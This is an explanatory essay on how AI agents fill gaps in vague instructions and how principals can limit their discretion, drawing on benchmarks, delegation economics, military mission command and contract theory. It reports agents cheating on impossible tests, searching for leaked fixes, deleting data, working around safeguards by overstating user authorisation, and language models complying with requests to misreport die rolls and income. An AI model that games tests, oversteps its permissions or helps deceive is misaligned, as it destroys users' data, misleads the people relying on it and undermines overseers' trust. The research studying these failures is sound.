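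Whether this behaviour is a violation depends on why someone wants the tests fixed, which isn't stated in "fix the failing tests". A company that wants a working program would be glad if the agent found a repair that someone had already written and checked, but researchers who want to measure the agent's skill would not. An agent given only the instruction may be unable to tell which of them it is working for.

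### Guessing, misreading and aiming to finish

An agent that deletes the wrong branch may have been unsure which branch the user meant and guessed without checking. It may instead have misread the user and been confident it had the right branch. Or it may have given little weight to anything but finishing the job. UnderSpecBench can't distinguish these explanations because each leads to the same deletion. The table lists some experiments that could.

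| Experiment | If the agent guesses | If it misreads the user | If it aims to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it acts, ask which object the user means | It lists several | It names the wrong one with confidence | It may answer correctly, then act differently |
| Give it an easy way to ask, and answer its questions | It asks often | It seldom asks | It asks when an answer would help it finish |
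| Tell it that reporting a problem is an acceptable result | It stops somewhat more often | Little changes | It stops much more often |

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, ran an experiment similar to the first, but on risk instead of intent. When asked about a risky action in general terms, such as deleting files without checking whether they matter, the models identified the danger more than 98% of the time. They identified it in records of particular runs 78% of the time on average, but acted safely in at most 26% of cases when put into the same situations as agents.

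The models were old, such as GPT-4o. Every situation came from a run in which some agent had already done something risky, so the last figure is lower than it would be in ordinary work. The gap still shows that an agent can do harm even when it can identify the danger. A prompt with safety guidelines raised GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour from 9% to 54%, so the model already had much of the knowledge but did not use it without the guidelines.

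Zhong and colleagues' results resemble those of the third experiment. When they let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate of passing impossible repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Misreading can't explain the large drops, because GPT-5 and o3 evidently could recognise that something was wrong with the task. They had kept trying to pass when they had no other way to finish.

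On the simpler tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time, whether the prompt told them to follow the specification "and pass all tests" or left those quoted words out. So the aim of passing didn't come only from the wording. It may also have come from the reports of failed tests that the agents got after each attempt.

Agents also tend to act when there is nothing to do. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of faults that someone had already repaired. Even the best models changed the program in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling agents to reproduce the fault first helped, so part of the problem was that they hadn't checked. But agents told to do this also left partly repaired faults unfinished.

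Training may have turned some of this into habit. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested agents in settings that didn't contain the official fix, and nearly all the models searched for it anyway. Gui argues that they learnt this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. But the agents searched mostly on the hardest problems and turned to more specialised methods as they went on, which looks more like pursuing a goal than habit alone.

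Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is also consistent with agents filling gaps in whatever way gets the job done. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored inside the company, the model worked around a safeguard, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic writes that these cases "were aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal", though this is the developer's own reading of its model's behaviour.

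The explanations probably apply to different cases. Guessing without checking fits the UnderSpecBench results best, because errors rose steeply when the target was vague and the agents could often have asked. The results on the impossible tests fit better with agents trying to finish the task, since they had a specification that ruled out what they did. Misreading is hardest to judge, because neither kind of test recorded what the agent thought the user meant before it acted.

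Researchers can find out more by rerunning an agent many times from a chosen point. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes this method, which works even when researchers can't see inside the model. In one case, o3 chose early on to read the source code of its test environment. It cheated more in reruns that began after that choice than in reruns where it made the choice afresh, which suggests that the choice contributes to the cheating. Researchers could do the same with a vague request to delete a branch, starting just after the agent has listed the branches. If the agent asks which one to delete in some reruns and picks different branches in others, it is probably guessing. If it picks the same wrong branch every time, it has more likely misread the user.

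## Limiting discretion without spelling out every action

The furniture maker who wants £200,000 for a second workshop could give an AI agent a list of forms to complete and emails to send, or let it choose its own methods within limits: approach only the lenders on this list, don't put the house at risk, spend at most £2,000 on fees, finish by 30 June, and ask before agreeing to anything.

Either way, the agent has fewer refinements to choose from, but the owner can write a limit without knowing a method that will work, as a step would require. The owner only has to know what would be unacceptable, which is much easier when nobody can predict what lenders will say. Limits also guarantee less than steps do, because they can ensure that no refinement does a certain kind of harm but not that the agent raises the money. Choosing them still takes judgment about the owner's goals, as the relocation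 argument implies, though the owner doesn't have to plan the work.

### What different limits leave open

| Limit | What the agent still has to judge | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Named target: only the lenders on the list | Which lender to approach, and what to offer | The list is out of date |
| Forbidden effect: no risk to the house | Whether a contract puts the house at risk | The contract puts the owner's savings at risk instead |
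| Permission: access to email but not to the bank account | What to write | An email commits the company to something |
| Time and budget: 30 June and £2,000 | How to use the time and money | The agent does serious harm quickly and cheaply |
| Duty to ask: before agreeing to anything | Whether a message counts as agreeing | The owner is away, or approves without reading |

Naming the target takes only a few extra words and limits discretion a lot, as the UnderSpecBench results showed. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* relates this to a US standard for computer access control, under which a system checks who is asking, what action they want, on which object and in what environment. Of these four, an instruction such as "Delete the old branch" specifies only the action.

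A plan can prohibit an action or an effect. "Don't run the delete command" is easy to check, but it leaves other ways to lose data. "Don't lose any data" covers all of them, but the agent has to predict which commands would cause a loss.

Written limits work only if the agent obeys them, while permissions work regardless because another system refuses the request. A token that couldn't delete volumes would have stopped the PocketOS agent, whatever its instructions were. Permissions are crude, though, because an access system can check names and amounts but usually not whether a deletion is sensible.

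A person can make that judgment if the system asks for approval each time. But people might stop reading the requests if they approve almost all of them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Limits on time and money are part of what Drexler calls *bounded tasks*. Drexler contrasts these with open-ended goals, which may give an agent a reason to secretly plan to gain more power. An agent that only has to make travel reservations within a budget has much less use for power. In the 2019 report, Drexler adds that restricting an AI system's resources and information restricts what it can do, and that a system can know a great deal about the world and still work on a narrow task. Limits on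 time and money protect best against slow or expensive harm, and would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

The value of a duty to ask depends on how well the agent judges when to ask. If an action has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost £10,000, the expected loss is £500, so it is worth asking a question that takes up £20 of the owner's time. But the agent has to estimate both the chance and the cost, and an agent that is confidently wrong will see no reason to ask. A rule such as "Ask before signing any contract" avoids this problem because the agent only has to recognise a contract.

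### How much freedom to give a biased executor

In economics, the theory of *delegation* is about how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you but wants something slightly different.

Suppose the furniture maker doesn't know how much to borrow. Any amount from nothing to £400,000 is equally likely to be right, and only the agent knows which is. The agent earns commission, so it always prefers to borrow somewhat more than that. The owner can't change the commission, but can decide which amounts the agent may choose.

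Let 1 stand for £400,000, θ for the right amount and θ + *b* for the amount the agent prefers, so *b* is the agent's bias. The owner's loss is the squared distance between the amount borrowed and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

With full freedom, the agent always borrows *b* too much, so the loss is *b*². If the owner fixes the amount in advance, the best choice is ½, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. A fully detailed plan has this same loss when the planner doesn't know θ.

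A cap combines the two. The agent borrows θ + *b* if that is below the cap *c*, and otherwise borrows *c*. It borrows *c* whenever θ is between *c* − *b* and 1, and the average of θ over that range is (1 + *c* − *b*)/2. The best cap equals this average, because the owner wants the amount that suits those cases best:

*c* = (1 + *c* − *b*)/2, so *c* = 1 − *b*

For values of θ up to 1 − 2*b*, the cap makes no difference and the loss is *b*². For the rest, which make up a share 2*b* of all cases, the cap is anywhere from *b* too high to *b* too low, and the average loss is *b*²/3. The overall expected loss is therefore:

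*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³

| Bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a fixed amount | How often the agent gets its preferred amount under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (£40,000) | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 | 80% |
| 0.25 (£100,000) | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 | 50% |
| 0.5 (£200,000) | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | Never, in effect |

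At *b* = 0.5, the agent always wants at least half of the maximum, so it always borrows exactly the cap. The owner gains nothing by letting the agent choose and might as well fix the amount.

According to Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, the economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1977 that the best rule in this setting is to permit a single unbroken range of choices. If the agent always wants more, that range has an upper limit.

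When the bias is small, most of the benefit comes from giving the agent freedom rather than from capping it. At *b* = 0.1, moving from a fixed amount to full freedom cuts the loss by 88%, and adding the cap removes only 13% of the remaining loss. Halving the bias would help far more than the cap, reducing the loss to 0.0025. Full freedom beats a fixed amount until *b* reaches about 0.29. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that delegating particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI system can be rational if the system is accurate enough or can do enough that people can't.

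#### When nobody knows the bias

The owner in this example knows the agent's bias, which is how much more than the ideal amount it wants to borrow. Nobody knows this about a language-model agent, whose bias could differ from one task to the next. If the owner sets the cap at 0.9, expecting a bias of 0.1, but the bias is actually 0.4, the expected loss is 0.1017, which is worse than fixing the amount. If the agent instead prefers to borrow 0.1 too little, the cap has no effect, and the owner needs a minimum.

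*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that when large errors harm the principal (the person delegating) enough, a single cap for all agents is best, whatever the mix of preferences among them. The principal can therefore choose this rule without knowing that mix, but still has to work out where to set the cap.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also drops the assumption that the principal knows which cases are likely, and looks for the rule with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. If the rule is fixed in advance, a cap below 1 is no improvement. The principal can do no better than allow every amount from 0 to 1 if *b* is at most ½, and fix the amount at ½ if *b* is larger. This is because any fixed rule under which the agent's choice varies leaves some case where the loss is at least *b*².

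Choosing the rule by lottery can reduce the worst-case loss. For *b* = 0.5, He and colleagues consider a lottery that allows only the amount ¼ with probability 1/3, and any amount from ½ to 1 with probability 2/3. It lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. The best lottery always allows one low default amount, never allows the amounts just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range. By their formula, it reduces the worst-case loss to about 0.166 at *b* = 0.5, but makes almost no difference at *b* = 0.1. The same lottery is still best if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias, provided that, as before, the agent never wants too little.

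The principal can also run this lottery as an approval process. It announces the lowest amount available above the default, and the agent either takes the default or applies for more. Some applications fail at random, and an agent whose application succeeds chooses freely within the higher range. This resembles a duty to ask, except that the agent can't ask for slightly more than the default, so it has a reason to apply only when it wants considerably more.

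In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) suggest limiting how many cases a system can affect if it might be hostile. In their model, an AI system advises on which patients need a treatment, and the designer decides what the system may know about them. Suppose 25% of patients need the treatment, and the system receives only one fact, which separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. It can't claim that most of the 99% need treatment, because the designer knows the overall figure. A hostile system can therefore cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients. A helpful system can do little good with so little information, so the designer has to weigh the chance that the system is hostile against the chance that it is helpful. The equivalent for a coding agent would be access to one database out of a hundred.

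#### Other assumptions that may not hold

The best shape for a limit depends on which cases are likely. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that an unbroken range is best when preferences are sufficiently aligned, but even a bias of 0.1 can be too much. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example in which the right amount is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. A principal who permits only those two amounts loses nothing. When 0.4 is right, the agent would prefer 0.5 but chooses 0.4 because it is closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is. The best cap, by comparison, has an expected loss of 0.005.

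The standard model also assumes that the executor already knows the right action, whereas the agents in the previous section often acted without checking. Ball and Gao study an agent that must make an effort to learn the right action. If the agent's bias is small, the principal should forbid the choices around its favourite guess, because this makes guessing less attractive than checking. This works on an agent that weighs effort against results. For a language model, an instruction to check first is simpler, and it helped in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests.

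Caps make sense for quantities, as in Jia's examples of spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and tariffs. But no cap can permit repairing a function and exclude deleting its test, because the two actions aren't different amounts of the same thing. Any limit is useful only if the executor keeps to it or another system enforces it.

### Mission orders and detailed orders

Armies face a similar choice. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012), a manual on command, favours *mission command* over *detailed command*. A detailed order prescribes how to do the job, while a mission order states the result and leaves most of the method to the subordinate. The Lightning Press, which publishes military reference guides, summarises the reasoning: no plan can cover every possibility, and no one person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important decision in combat.

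Mission orders come with a statement of the *commander's intent*, which gives the purpose of the operation and the situation it should produce. According to Army doctrine quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command* (2022), the statement helps subordinates achieve the desired results "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

A later edition of the U.S. Army manual uses Ulysses S. Grant's 1864 orders to William Sherman as an example. Grant told Sherman to break up the opposing army, get as far into enemy territory as he could and damage the enemy's resources for war. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan of operations as soon as possible, which let him check how Sherman had understood the order before the campaign began. A user can check an AI agent's understanding in the same way, with little effort, by asking for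 its plan before it acts.

A statement of purpose can replace many prohibitions. Given the instruction "Fix the failing tests, because visitors can't see the last day of the conference", an executor can infer that deleting the tests won't help, even though the instruction doesn't mention deletion. But the executor will infer this only if it is working toward the purpose. Mission orders therefore still rely on the executor's judgment and give it a purpose to judge by.

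They also depend on qualities that an order can't supply. Joint Base Langley-Eustis lists the U.S. Army's seven principles of mission command, which include competence, trust and shared understanding. Officers build these over years of training and working together. A user may have no such history with a new AI model, and is often still deciding whether to trust it.

General Townsend, quoted in the base's article, said that many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere". Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* attributes the confusion to vague earlier doctrine, under which senior leaders still expected to keep a good deal of control while their subordinates expected more independence.

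### Letting outside norms fill the gaps

Contracts leave gaps too. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People leave gaps because they can't think of everything, because writing it all down costs too much, or because a court couldn't verify some of the facts. Sometimes they leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that, for similar reasons, designers will routinely and unavoidably give AI systems goals that don't quite match what people want.

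In their main example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. One day a vase is in its path. Its reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human mover with the same contract would walk around it. Courts and customs add an implied term against such damage, and a mover who ignores it may have to pay for the vase, lose future work or feel ashamed.

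A general limit, such as "have as little effect on the surroundings as possible", doesn't replace this knowledge. The boxes may contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, and nobody may care about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the same people may believe that breaking it will make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to be able to consult the norms of the people around them, because writing a fixed set of built-in values would be as impossible as writing a complete contract.

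Language models have since learnt a lot about such norms from text, and one controlling a robot would probably know to avoid the vase. But the mover also has a reason to follow the norm. Tang and colleagues' agents often failed to act on what they knew about risk, so knowing the norms can't replace permissions.

Precise limits on some parts of a job can lead to worse work on the parts left unspecified. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research about jobs in which only some parts are easy to measure. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time teaching creative problem-solving. Similarly, a strict deadline can make an agent less careful when it has to choose between speed and care.

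They also suggest that an AI system's willingness to ask for human input could indicate how closely its aims match people's. A system loses more from being overruled by a person if its aims are very different. But counting questions wouldn't work, because a system could ask about matters where it already agrees with people and decide the others itself.

### Vague instructions and responsibility

Vague instructions can also let the person who gives them profit from something they wouldn't openly ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in 13 experiments. In the first main study, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point that they, or a machine acting for them, reported. They could therefore earn more by having the reports overstate the rolls. Köbis and colleagues assigned them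 at random to four groups:

| How participants produced the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told a machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train a machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people gave very similar results, although participants could choose whether to delegate and only about half did.

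Someone who wanted a machine to cheat by rules had to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6", while someone using the dial didn't have to write any such instruction. The percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a person who set it at random would have chosen that one 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported, so their way of counting honesty doesn't explain the whole effect.

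Vagueness doesn't always have this effect. When 390 other people wrote instructions in their own words, about 25% asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They asked for it about as often when instructing a person as when instructing a machine. People may be more tempted to cheat by a control with a "profit" setting than by writing their own instructions.

The executors differed much more. People told to cheat fully complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die task and 60% in a similar task about declaring income for tax. Delegating to a machine may therefore remove a check that another person would have provided. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

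Köbis and colleagues also tested written limits. A general reminder that dishonesty violates "fairness and integrity" had little effect on most of the models. The most effective limit was a specific prohibition at the end of the user's instructions: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". This is a forbidden effect, as defined above, and someone had to foresee that particular kind of cheating to write it.

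People can also avoid responsibility by choosing who carries out a decision. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to delegate a decision about donating money tended to pick the agents who would donate least. But the paper itself found, as its title indicates, that delegating decisions to artificial agents can encourage cooperation when a group faces a shared risk.

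If the furniture maker tells an agent to get the loan "whatever it takes" and the agent exaggerates the company's sales, the owner can say nobody asked for that. The agent has no money or reputation to lose, and the bank can't easily tell whose decision it was. In a detailed plan, someone would have had to write down the false figure. A limit such as "use only the sales figures in last year's accounts" also makes clear who is responsible, while still letting the agent choose how to approach the bank.
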